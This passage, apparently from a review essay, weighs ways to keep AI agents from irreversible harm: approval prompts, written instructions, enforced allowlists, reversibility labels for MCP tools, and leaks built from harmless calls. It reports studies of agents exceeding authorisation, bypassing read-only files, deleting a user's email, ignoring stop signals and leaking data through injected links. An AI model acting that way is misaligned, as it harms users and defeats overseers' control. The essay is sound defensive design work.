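Even people who read a request may not be able to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Clearer prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

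| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

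The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the benefit came mainly from giving people more information. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. Real users would probably do worse, since they see far fewer unsafe requests and so have less reason to expect one.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

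Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had none of their own code at risk, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. An agent that looks for another route after each refusal may get several chances to find a dangerous command that the classifier misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

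Letting users write rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted seven things that nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of these attempts, while people who first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, blocked about 40%.

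However, the rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The developers' list of reversible tools resembles a set of "never" rules, so Yan's result is not evidence against it.

A gate could reduce fatigue by letting reversible calls through and requiring approval only for the rest, which make up a small share of most agents' calls. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action is reversible. Monitoring the agent would also work better with such a gate, because a person who notices a wrong address ten minutes late can still restore the old one.

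The shop's list still has the problem of human approval, because support workers approve an irreversible action every time they send one of the agent's drafts. The shop could automatically flag unusual drafts, such as those that mention another customer's order, so that workers know which ones to read closely.

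## Whether written instructions to the model would be enough

Somebody has to build and maintain the software behind a tool list, a runtime or a gate. Giving the agent every tool, with written instructions for using them, would be much less work. The online shop could keep `send_email` and `issue_refund` and add a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program sends the model with each request.

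### The case for instructions

An instruction takes almost no effort to write, and it can express conditions that no schema can. The shop could tell the agent to email tracking numbers itself but leave anything that sounds like a complaint to the staff. When the policy changes, somebody edits the instruction. Fixed restrictions are clumsier, and in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) expect users to quickly disable blanket ones such as cutting off network access. However, they propose finer restrictions as the remedy, not instructions.

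Instructions also work much of the time. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 76 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, that tempt an agent to do more than the user asked. Each request had two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was authorised to do. This statement cut the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 17.1% to 0% for GLM-4.6 and from 15.8% to 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the researchers had picked these requests by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and other details, the difference between the two versions for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

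Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) looked at what coding agents do when a file they need to edit is read-only. Without a written rule, three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 cases. A project rule against doing so ended the bypasses in GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 cases.

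That is a large effect for a few lines of text. But a developer who sees no failures in 100 tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. At that rate, an agent in the same situation 1,000 times could fail up to about 30 times. The result also applies only to the model tested, so the developer has to test again whenever the model changes.

### Uppala's test of a written allowlist

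*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a written allowlist and an enforced one. Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on real services, tagged each with a domain such as payments, analytics or messaging, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its domain. Some tasks contain an open request for the forbidden operation, and others only imply it. Some include a claim that a senior person has approved an exception, and the rest start with a harmless request that leads to a forbidden one.

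Each model faced every task in three conditions. In the first, it saw between 71 and 182 tools from both domains and had no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, and the system prompt listed the permitted ones by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The proxy also checked each call again before passing it on. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

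| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 48% to 68% range to models with explicit instructions, but its results show that these rates come from models with no guidance.

The written allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was most likely to choose a forbidden tool when a task claimed senior approval, and did so in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the allowlist. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, the allowlist did not help Qwen, which chose a forbidden tool in 52% of them without it and 58% with it.

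The proxy let through zero forbidden calls because it is designed to block them, so running 200 tasks adds little evidence for that result. It depends on whether the tools are tagged correctly and the agent has the right credentials. If somebody tagged a refund tool as analytics, the proxy would offer it to an analytics agent.

Uppala tested two small open models and one of Anthropic's cheaper models, using a single wording of the allowlist. He also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't decline, even though declining was the right response to most of these tasks. The rates therefore probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use.

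A follow-up experiment let the models decline. It had 140 ordinary requests that permitted tools could handle and 100 that they could not:

| Model | Ordinary requests completed, allowlist in prompt | Ordinary requests completed, proxy | Called no tool when none would do, allowlist in prompt | Called no tool when none would do, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
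| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

Hiding the forbidden tools improved Llama's results on ordinary requests but worsened Qwen's. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so Qwen's decline must come from how the model responded to the shorter tool list. Qwen seems to have become more likely to call no tool, which was correct only for the impossible requests.

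The strongest result in favor of written instructions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called no tool for 99 of the 100 impossible requests when given only a written allowlist. But it also completed fewer than a fifth of the ordinary requests, so it may have been reluctant to call tools at all.

### When the instruction doesn't cover the case

Uppala's prompt named every permitted tool, but most users write much less and expect the agent to work out the rest. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what its user authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a programming error and lets it consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there under the user's name.

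The study ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

The results give little support to the hope that more capable models will solve the problem on their own:

- Agents that completed more tasks did not overstep less. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped far more often.
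- The rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague request or an inconvenient procedure led agents to overstep in 23.5% of runs. Malicious instructions planted in the agent's reading did so in 17.6%.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may reduce overstepping, or more careful agents may also ask more.

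The 19.2% measures how well agents infer an unwritten limit, not whether they disobey a written one, since the tasks never tell the agent which action is off limits. It also doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures. A developer can write down the limits that come to mind, but the next failure may be one nobody thought of, like the web request that the PocketOS agent's rule on Git commands did not cover.

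A list of reversible tools would not stop all of this overstepping either. An agent that archives emails when the user only wanted suggestions is still exceeding its authority, even if the emails can be moved back to the inbox. The list would have stopped the forum post, though, because posting is irreversible.

### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

A developer can also put the warning next to the tool instead of in a general rule. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with eight models and 544 scenarios (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with far more power than the job needs, and any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal HR form or write directly to the database. Each standard tool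 fails the first time with a temporary error and works the second time, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

The researchers added a label to each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do, and with both together. The table shows how often five of the models called a powerful tool at any point:

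| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels look much better on the study's main measure, which counts a powerful tool only if the agent called it before trying all the standard ones. Labels cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate on this measure from 38.4% to 19.1%. In most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed the switch. The agent tried each standard tool once, got three errors and then called a powerful tool anyway. When the powerful tools are irreversible, the count that includes these later calls matters more, because deleting a database does the same damage even if the agent tries the standard tools first.

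A control label that gave each tool's response time did not reduce the use of powerful tools, so the models were reacting to what the privilege labels meant. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

The last two rows of the table support the case for instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool even without guidance, and with an instruction they almost never did. Claude's use was low partly because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure. It completed 19.9% of scenarios without guidance and 32.0% with the instruction.

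Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but do not replace it. The shop's list keeps the irreversible tools out of the agent's reach, and written instructions could help the agent choose among the six that remain, for instance by telling it to hand a deletion request to a person instead of adding a note.

### When the instruction disappears

An instruction can also fail because the model no longer has it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting emails without asking.

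Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once, and that the shortened version left out her instruction. The same workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, and Yue called trusting it with the real one a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Fortune).

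Her screenshot shows three messages over about two minutes telling the agent to stop. The agent kept running commands, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Developers can guard against this failure by putting standing rules in a system prompt that the software resends in full after every compaction. Yue had typed hers as an ordinary message, as most users would. Compaction can't remove a list of allowed tools in the executor, because that list is never part of the conversation. If Yue's agent had only had a tool for proposing deletions, it couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction.

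The reason her stop messages failed may apply more widely. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes tests in which agents received a written signal to halt partway through a task. Two OpenAI models continued in all 40 runs, including the 20 where the signal was in the prompt and they acknowledged it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. When software outside the model ended the agent's loop, it stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the same task relied on cooperation. Some of these models are now old, and current ones may stop more readily.

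### A rule outside the model: Google Cloud

Google Cloud already lets customers set a limit that doesn't depend on the model. Many of its services offer tools to agents through MCP servers, and each tool can be marked as read-only. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a short rule that denies everyone the use of any tool without this mark. If an agent calls one, the request fails with an error. Unmarked tools are treated as able to make changes, so the rule denies them by default.

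An administrator can apply the deny rule to one project or a whole organisation, and no prompt can change it. Google Cloud checks deny rules before any rule that grants access, so a permission granted elsewhere doesn't override them. Administrators can exempt particular accounts, such as those used in emergencies, and the rule wouldn't apply to an agent running under an exempt account.

The rule is stricter than a list of reversible tools. If the shop's six tools ran on Google Cloud, the rule would let the agent use only `get_order` and `search_orders`. It would block the four tools that write data, even though staff can undo all the changes those tools make. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that customers can also grant access to tools by name, which is closer to what the shop needs.

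The rule has several gaps. It covers only Google Cloud's own MCP servers, so tools from other companies need a separate limit. It can't control the server for Resource Manager, the service that organises a customer's projects and folders. It also applies only to calls made through MCP. An agent with a shell and a suitable credential could send the same request directly to the service, much as the PocketOS agent did with curl. To prevent this, the customer also has to remove the agent's permission to change the underlying data.

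Finally, the rule is only as good as the markings, and somebody has to decide that a tool deserves one.

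## Whether a tool can be certified reversible in advance

A list of reversible tools is reliable only if the tools are labeled correctly. Zhai and colleagues assume that developers know a task's reversibility ratio before the agent starts, because the ratio depends only on which tools the developers provide. Supporters of gates doubt this, since the same tool can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another.

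Waghmare and Sufi provide the most detailed evidence. They labelled 536 real tools, reviewed a sample of the labels, compared the labels with hints from the tools' makers, and tested whether they could undo several of the actions. Labels for read-only tools were fairly reliable, but a list of reversible tools depends on the labels for exact undo, which were much less reliable.

### The five classes

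Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls by what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | A tool with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act freely | Show the changes staged in Git |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a full record of the earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Commit changes in Git |
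| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Create a table in SQLite |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Unstage changes in Git |
| R4, irreversible | No action can restore or offset the effect | Never act alone | Run a SQL command that writes data |

R0, R1, R2 and R4 correspond closely to read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 is an added class that also covers changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical state. The PocketOS deletion would probably count as R3 to someone who knew that Railway kept off-site copies, and as R4 to someone who didn't. A list of reversible tools can include only those in R0 and R1.

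Each class describes a call that does what the agent asked. Bugs don't change a tool's class, so a restorable tool that sometimes overwrites the wrong record is still R1.

Ordinary software, with no language model involved, assigns the class to each call:

1. It looks up the tool in the registry, the collection of labelled tools. If the tool has no record and no trusted hint, the call is R4.
2. It starts from the class of the worst thing the tool can do.
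3. It goes through the tool's argument rules in order and applies the first one that matches.
4. If no rule matches, for example because an argument is missing, the call keeps its starting class.

Argument rules can classify some calls to a dangerous tool as safe. For example, a file-editing tool may offer a preview that shows the edit without making it. A rule can lower a call to R0 if its arguments specify a preview, while every other call keeps the higher class.

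Waghmare and Sufi checked 58 rules of this kind, covering 40 tools, and got the expected class in all 738 checks. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the result shows that the software follows the rules, not whether the rules are right.

Developers can also lower a tool's class for their own system if they record a reason, such as that the system saves a copy of the state before each call. They can't do this for a tool that discloses information, because restoring a saved copy doesn't undo a disclosure.

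### How the labels fared in a review

The registry covers tools on 20 MCP servers, and Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including every tool labelled R1 or R2:

| Draft label | Tools in the registry | Tools reviewed | Same class in the review | Stricter class | Looser class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
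| R2 | 18 | 18 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 536 | 150 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

Sufi left two of the R2 tools unrated for lack of evidence about how they work, which leaves 148 ratings.

Most of the registry's tools only read data. Of the 203 that do more, 31 were labelled R1 in the draft and 115 were labelled R4. The reviewed labels mostly matched the draft at the two extremes, but only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept that label. Fifteen moved to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. Sufi gave R1 to only one other tool, which had been labelled R4 in the draft.

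The boundary between R1 and R2 is the important one for a developer drawing up a list of allowed tools. A developer using the draft labels would allow 65 of the sampled tools. Using the review's ratings, the developer would keep only 29 of those, 28 of which are read-only.

The review was not independent, so it doesn't show that the draft labels are wrong. Sufi had helped write the classification. For 139 of the 148 ratings, an AI system proposed the class and Sufi approved the proposals in batches. At least one proposal was mistaken, rating a browser search tool R0 and missing an option that writes the results to a file. No second person rated the tools separately, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

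Many of the differences between reviewers' ratings also come from unsettled definitions. The classification ignores incidental notifications, but a reviewer who counts everyone who might notice a change will rate more tools as irreversible. Reviewers can differ over who can carry out the recovery, or whether to count a possible failure. Clearer instructions could settle some of these differences without new facts about the tools.

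Independent raters have done better on the simpler question of whether a tool is destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026), a study of tools in the official MCP registry, counts a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models from different companies separately read the code of 366 tools and agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

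Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had labelled the tool destructive, but the people judged its action reversible or harmless.

Raters who read the code can mostly agree on which tools could do irreversible damage. It seems much harder to judge whether an undo restores the earlier state exactly or only nearly. Waghmare and Sufi proposed an experiment with three raters to test this, but they have not carried it out.

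### Hints from the tools' makers

The people who write a tool know its code, so developers might hope to rely on their labels instead. Under MCP, a server can attach four hints to each tool, which the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) describes:

| Hint | What it indicates | What the protocol assumes if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | The tool makes changes |
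| Destructive | Whether its changes destroy something or only add to it | They may destroy something |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it is not safe |
| Open-world | Whether the tool deals with people or systems outside its own domain | It does |

Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes. Read-only tools become R0, and all other open-world tools become R4. Of the remaining tools, which stay within their own domain, the destructive ones become R3 and the rest become R1. No combination becomes R2, because no hint covers whether a further action could make up for the effects or what that would cost.

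Hints and draft labels could be compared for 481 tools, and they differed for 118. The hints were stricter in 85 of those cases and looser in 33. An allowlist built from the hints would include 20 tools that the draft labels exclude and omit 41 that the draft labels allow.

The hints were least useful for tools that make changes. Of the 18 tools they put in R1, the draft labels put 10 in R2 or higher. A likely reason is that "not destructive" only means a tool adds things, and people can't always remove the additions without a trace.

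Ten tools that the registry labels R4 had hints describing them as read-only. Some of these draft labels may be wrong. But a tool can also disclose the user's data without changing it, and the read-only hint doesn't rule that out.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that defines the hints, requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a hint it couldn't trust. The Model Context Protocol blog leaves developers to decide how much weight to give the hints, and advises them to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls, such as an executor that refuses unlisted tools.

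Google Cloud's rule blocking tools that aren't marked read-only is better justified, because it covers only Google's own servers, which its customers already trust with their data.

Many tools have no safety hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and got 195 to run. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had none, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. Studies of popular servers therefore probably overstate how common the hints are.

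### When the description doesn't match the code

A developer who doesn't trust the hints might read each tool's description instead. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or about 10%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. In a test on real tools, 96% of the mismatches the model flagged were real.

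The most common mismatch was a description that promised more than the code could do, which usually means that a task fails. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. Several of the examples would have misled anyone labelling tools by their descriptions:

- A tool for converting PDF files "locally" uploaded them to an outside service.
- A trading tool promised to ask for the user's approval before it submitted an order, but its code submitted the order directly.
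- A tool for running SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database accepted any command and saved the changes.

The first tool looks like R0 or R1 from its description but is R4 in practice. Any of these mismatches could be accidental. A programmer may change the code and forget to update the description.

### Why SELECT does not mean read-only

SQL commands that read data begin with the word SELECT, so a developer could try to fix the salaries tool by accepting only commands that begin with that word.

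But a SELECT command can also call functions, which are small programs stored in the database. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, allows these functions to have side effects, and its documentation requires programmers to mark those that do as "volatile". Suppose an engineer at the online shop wrote a function called `close_old_orders()`, which closes every order more than a year old and returns the number it closed. `SELECT close_old_orders()` looks like a read but could change thousands of orders.

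Looking for functions marked "volatile" would not settle the matter, because the programmer chooses the mark and can choose wrongly.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a rule which lowers a tool's class match one specific safe form of the call. The shop's `search_orders` tool runs a fixed query, so the developers only have to check that query and any functions it calls. They can also give the tool a database account without permission to change data, which protects the orders even if they misread the query.

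### What came back when the researchers tried to undo actions

Waghmare and Sufi also ran tools on real MCP servers, undid what the tools had done, and compared the result with the starting state. The table shows four tools in cases where nobody else changed anything before the undo:

| Action | Undo | Earlier state restored? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit changes in Git | Soft reset | Yes |
| Commit during an unfinished merge | Soft reset | No, Git loses the markers of the merge |
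| Create an ordinary SQLite table | Drop the table | Yes |
| Create a table with automatic numbering | Drop the table | No, an empty internal table remains |
| Unstage a file in Git | Stage it again | Yes |
| Unstage a file edited since it was staged | Stage it again | No, Git stages the newer version |
| Update rows in SQLite | The database's rollback command | No, the tool has already made the update final |
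| Update rows after saving the old values | Write the old values back | Yes |

Each of the four tools has one successful undo and one failed undo, so no single label fits all of its uses. The R1 label for committing in Git is too lenient during a merge. The R2 label for creating a table is too strict for an ordinary table. Updating rows is R4 by default, but the researchers could restore the exact old values when they had saved them first.

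The Git failure is easy to miss because the files look right without the lost markers. A merge combines two lines of work, and the markers identify the one being merged in. Without them, the next commit will not record that the two lines were combined.

The leftover table in SQLite matters much less, and a developer could reasonably ignore it. But then the list no longer guarantees exact restoration, and somebody has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

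Closing a browser tab depends on even more. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab, and then reopened it with the browser's own command for restoring closed tabs:

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved by the page | Draft returned | Draft returned | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saved every change | Draft returned | Draft returned | Draft returned |
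| Rich text editor, nothing saved by the page | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Whether unsaved drafts survived also depended on how the researchers returned to the page. When they opened its address anew, the drafts were gone in all three browsers. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also lost unsaved text in a plain text box.

These tests show that a developer can't label a tool for closing tabs without knowing which browser the agent uses, how the page stores text and how the user would get the text back. The draft registry puts the tool in R3. The tests don't prove that Safari is worse at restoring drafts, because the researchers operated Safari through its ordinary desktop windows and automated the other two browsers without a visible window, which may explain part of the difference.

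These experiments are all small, with two versions of the text in each case. The researchers repeated every test and got the same results. They chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an undo fails in general.

### Labels with conditions

The Git result suggests a better kind of label: a commit is reversible if no merge is pending. Planning researchers have a precise definition for this. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility relative to a set of states *S*. An action *a* is uniformly reversible over *S* if a single sequence of actions *π* undoes it from every state in *S* where the action is possible:

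*π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s* for every such state *s*.

For a Git commit, the undo *π* is the soft reset. In the tests, the equation holds if *S* contains only repositories with no merge pending, but fails if *S* contains every repository. Labeling a tool "reversible" without a condition means that its undo works from every state, which is the strongest version of the definition and the easiest to refute.

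Finding an undo automatically is hard. Faber and colleagues explain that deciding whether an action has a reasonably short undo that works from every state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Under standard assumptions, the problem is even harder when the undo only has to work from states that meet a given condition. Developers with a short list of tools avoid the search by writing each undo themselves, but they still have to find the conditions under which it works.

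An undo can also consist of steps that may fail. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, separate actions that an agent may be able to undo from actions that it is certain to be able to undo, and put a price on both. Suppose an action has several possible outcomes. For each outcome *o*, write best(*o*) for the cost of the cheapest successful way back and worst(*o*) for the cost of the most expensive one that could arise under a given recovery plan. Within a budget *k*, the action is

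- weakly reversible if best(*o*) ≤ *k* for every outcome;
- strongly reversible if the plan is sure to lead back and worst(*o*) ≤ *k* for every outcome.

In their example, every step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible with a budget of 1 because one step restores the earlier state in either outcome. If the item goes into the cart, the agent removes it, and if the item has become unavailable, the agent searches for it again.

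To undo an order that has shipped, the agent has to return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart, at a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, which means another search. The number of attempts can't be known in advance, so the worst-case cost has no limit. Placing an order is therefore weakly reversible with a budget of 12, but not strongly reversible with any budget.

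Canonaco and colleagues suggest that a person approve any action without an acceptable strong budget. A list of reversible tools needs to use the strong budget too, so a tool that makes hotel reservations doesn't belong on it if the agent can cancel them only with the hotel's agreement.

Both definitions make certification possible, but only for a formal model of the tools, which somebody has to write and can get wrong. Kang and colleagues likewise say that carefully preparing POLAR's hand-written relations "does not guarantee their correctness". For example, if the model of Git leaves out the merge markers, a program will wrongly certify the soft reset as a perfect undo.

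### What defaults, narrow arguments and tests can fix

Supporters of a list can reply that imperfect labels are acceptable if most of the errors keep tools off the list. Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown calls as R4 for this reason. The shop's developers could likewise exclude any tool whose undo they had not tested.

Yao and colleagues estimated how such a default would affect whether applications ask a person for approval. They paired destructive tools from their sample with 25 applications that connect to MCP servers. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without approval under the application's default settings. If every application asked for approval unless a hint marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%.

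That default would also produce many unnecessary requests. For tools that looked destructive but were not, the application would ask the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. With a list, the developers would exclude those tools instead.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their makers had marked as safe. A cautious default protects against missing labels but not wrong ones. It wouldn't have caught the mistake about Git commits, because that tool already had an R1 label.

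Restricting a tool's arguments helps when the danger is visible in the call. Developers can require the preview option on a file editor, or replace free-form SQL with a fixed query. But the arguments of a Git commit don't show whether a merge is pending, and a request to close a tab looks the same whether or not the page holds an unsaved draft. In those cases the executor has to check the state of the system just before the call, as the shop's executor does when it confirms that the warehouse has not packed an order. The reversible label then depends partly on a check at run time, though this check is much simpler than a model that judges every call.

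Testing can find the conditions that a label is missing, as it did with Git merges, and a developer could now add a check for pending merges. But a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try, and it can't establish that nobody outside saw a change. Suppose the shop's live system passes every new address to a courier company, but the test system doesn't. The developers could test `change_address` thousands of times without discovering that it discloses customers' addresses.

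A correct label can also become outdated. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five of them silently. The official registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so a developer can't look up what changed. The MCP specification recommends that servers that support notifications send one when their list of tools changes, but a tool's code can change while its entry stays the same.

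Railway made volume deletion reversible when it added a 48-hour delay to its API. If Railway removed the delay, a developer who had listed volume deletion as reversible might not find out until an agent deleted a volume.

If a tool runs on the developers' own machines, they can fix its version and repeat the tests before each update. This works for the shop's six tools, which its developers wrote themselves, but not for tools that run on somebody else's servers. In August 2026, Afsar found that 12,004 of the 24,135 servers in the official registry were available only as hosted services. A developer who uses one of these usually can't read its code or keep the old version, and has to rely on the operator's promise that the undo will still work.

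## Whether reversible calls can add up to an irreversible result

If the shop's developers have labelled every tool correctly and every undo works, staff can run the undos in reverse order and restore the data the agent started with. But the proof of this assumes that no outsider sees anything, that nobody else edits the same records in the meantime, and that the agent can act only through the listed tools. If one of these assumptions fails, a series of harmless-looking calls can do something nobody can undo.

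### How reading turns into leaking

Many customers ask the shop where their parcel is. The developers could give the agent a tool called `fetch_page`, which opens a courier's tracking page. The tool changes nothing, so the agent's reversibility ratio would stay at 1.

But opening a web page sends its address to the site's owner, and the address can contain other text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address containing private data, then read the data in the site's logs. The request may run in the background, for example to load an image, so the user may never notice. In the shop, a malicious email could get the agent to look up an order and then open a page whose address includes the customer's name and street.

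The proof doesn't cover this because it is only about the shop's data. The whole situation is a pair (*d*, *k*), where *d* is the data and *k* is what outsiders know. `fetch_page` leaves *d* unchanged, so its undo is to do nothing, and staff can restore *d*. But the call may have added to *k*, and no tool can remove that knowledge.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this problem. Let *u*₁ be the ability to read private data, *u*₂ the ability to contact an outside site, and *f* a leak. If the only rule is

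{*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*},

then an agent with just one of these abilities can never cause a leak, but an agent with both can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The consequence for a list of tools is that developers can check reversibility one tool at a time, but they have to check for leaks across the whole list.

The Model Context Protocol blog uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent already has the first two because it reads orders and customers' emails. It lacks the third because its drafts go only to staff, but adding `fetch_page` would supply it. Users of the protocol often combine tools from several servers in one session, so a tool's author can't know whether it will supply the last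 of the three.

### A replay of recorded attacks

A gate can catch this kind of leak only if it tracks what the agent has read. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that standard authorisation software evaluates each request separately, so it can't easily block a message to an outside recipient based on something confidential the agent read ten calls earlier.

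Waghmare and Sufi built a session guard, a gate that keeps track of earlier calls. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all of the call's destinations are on an approved list.

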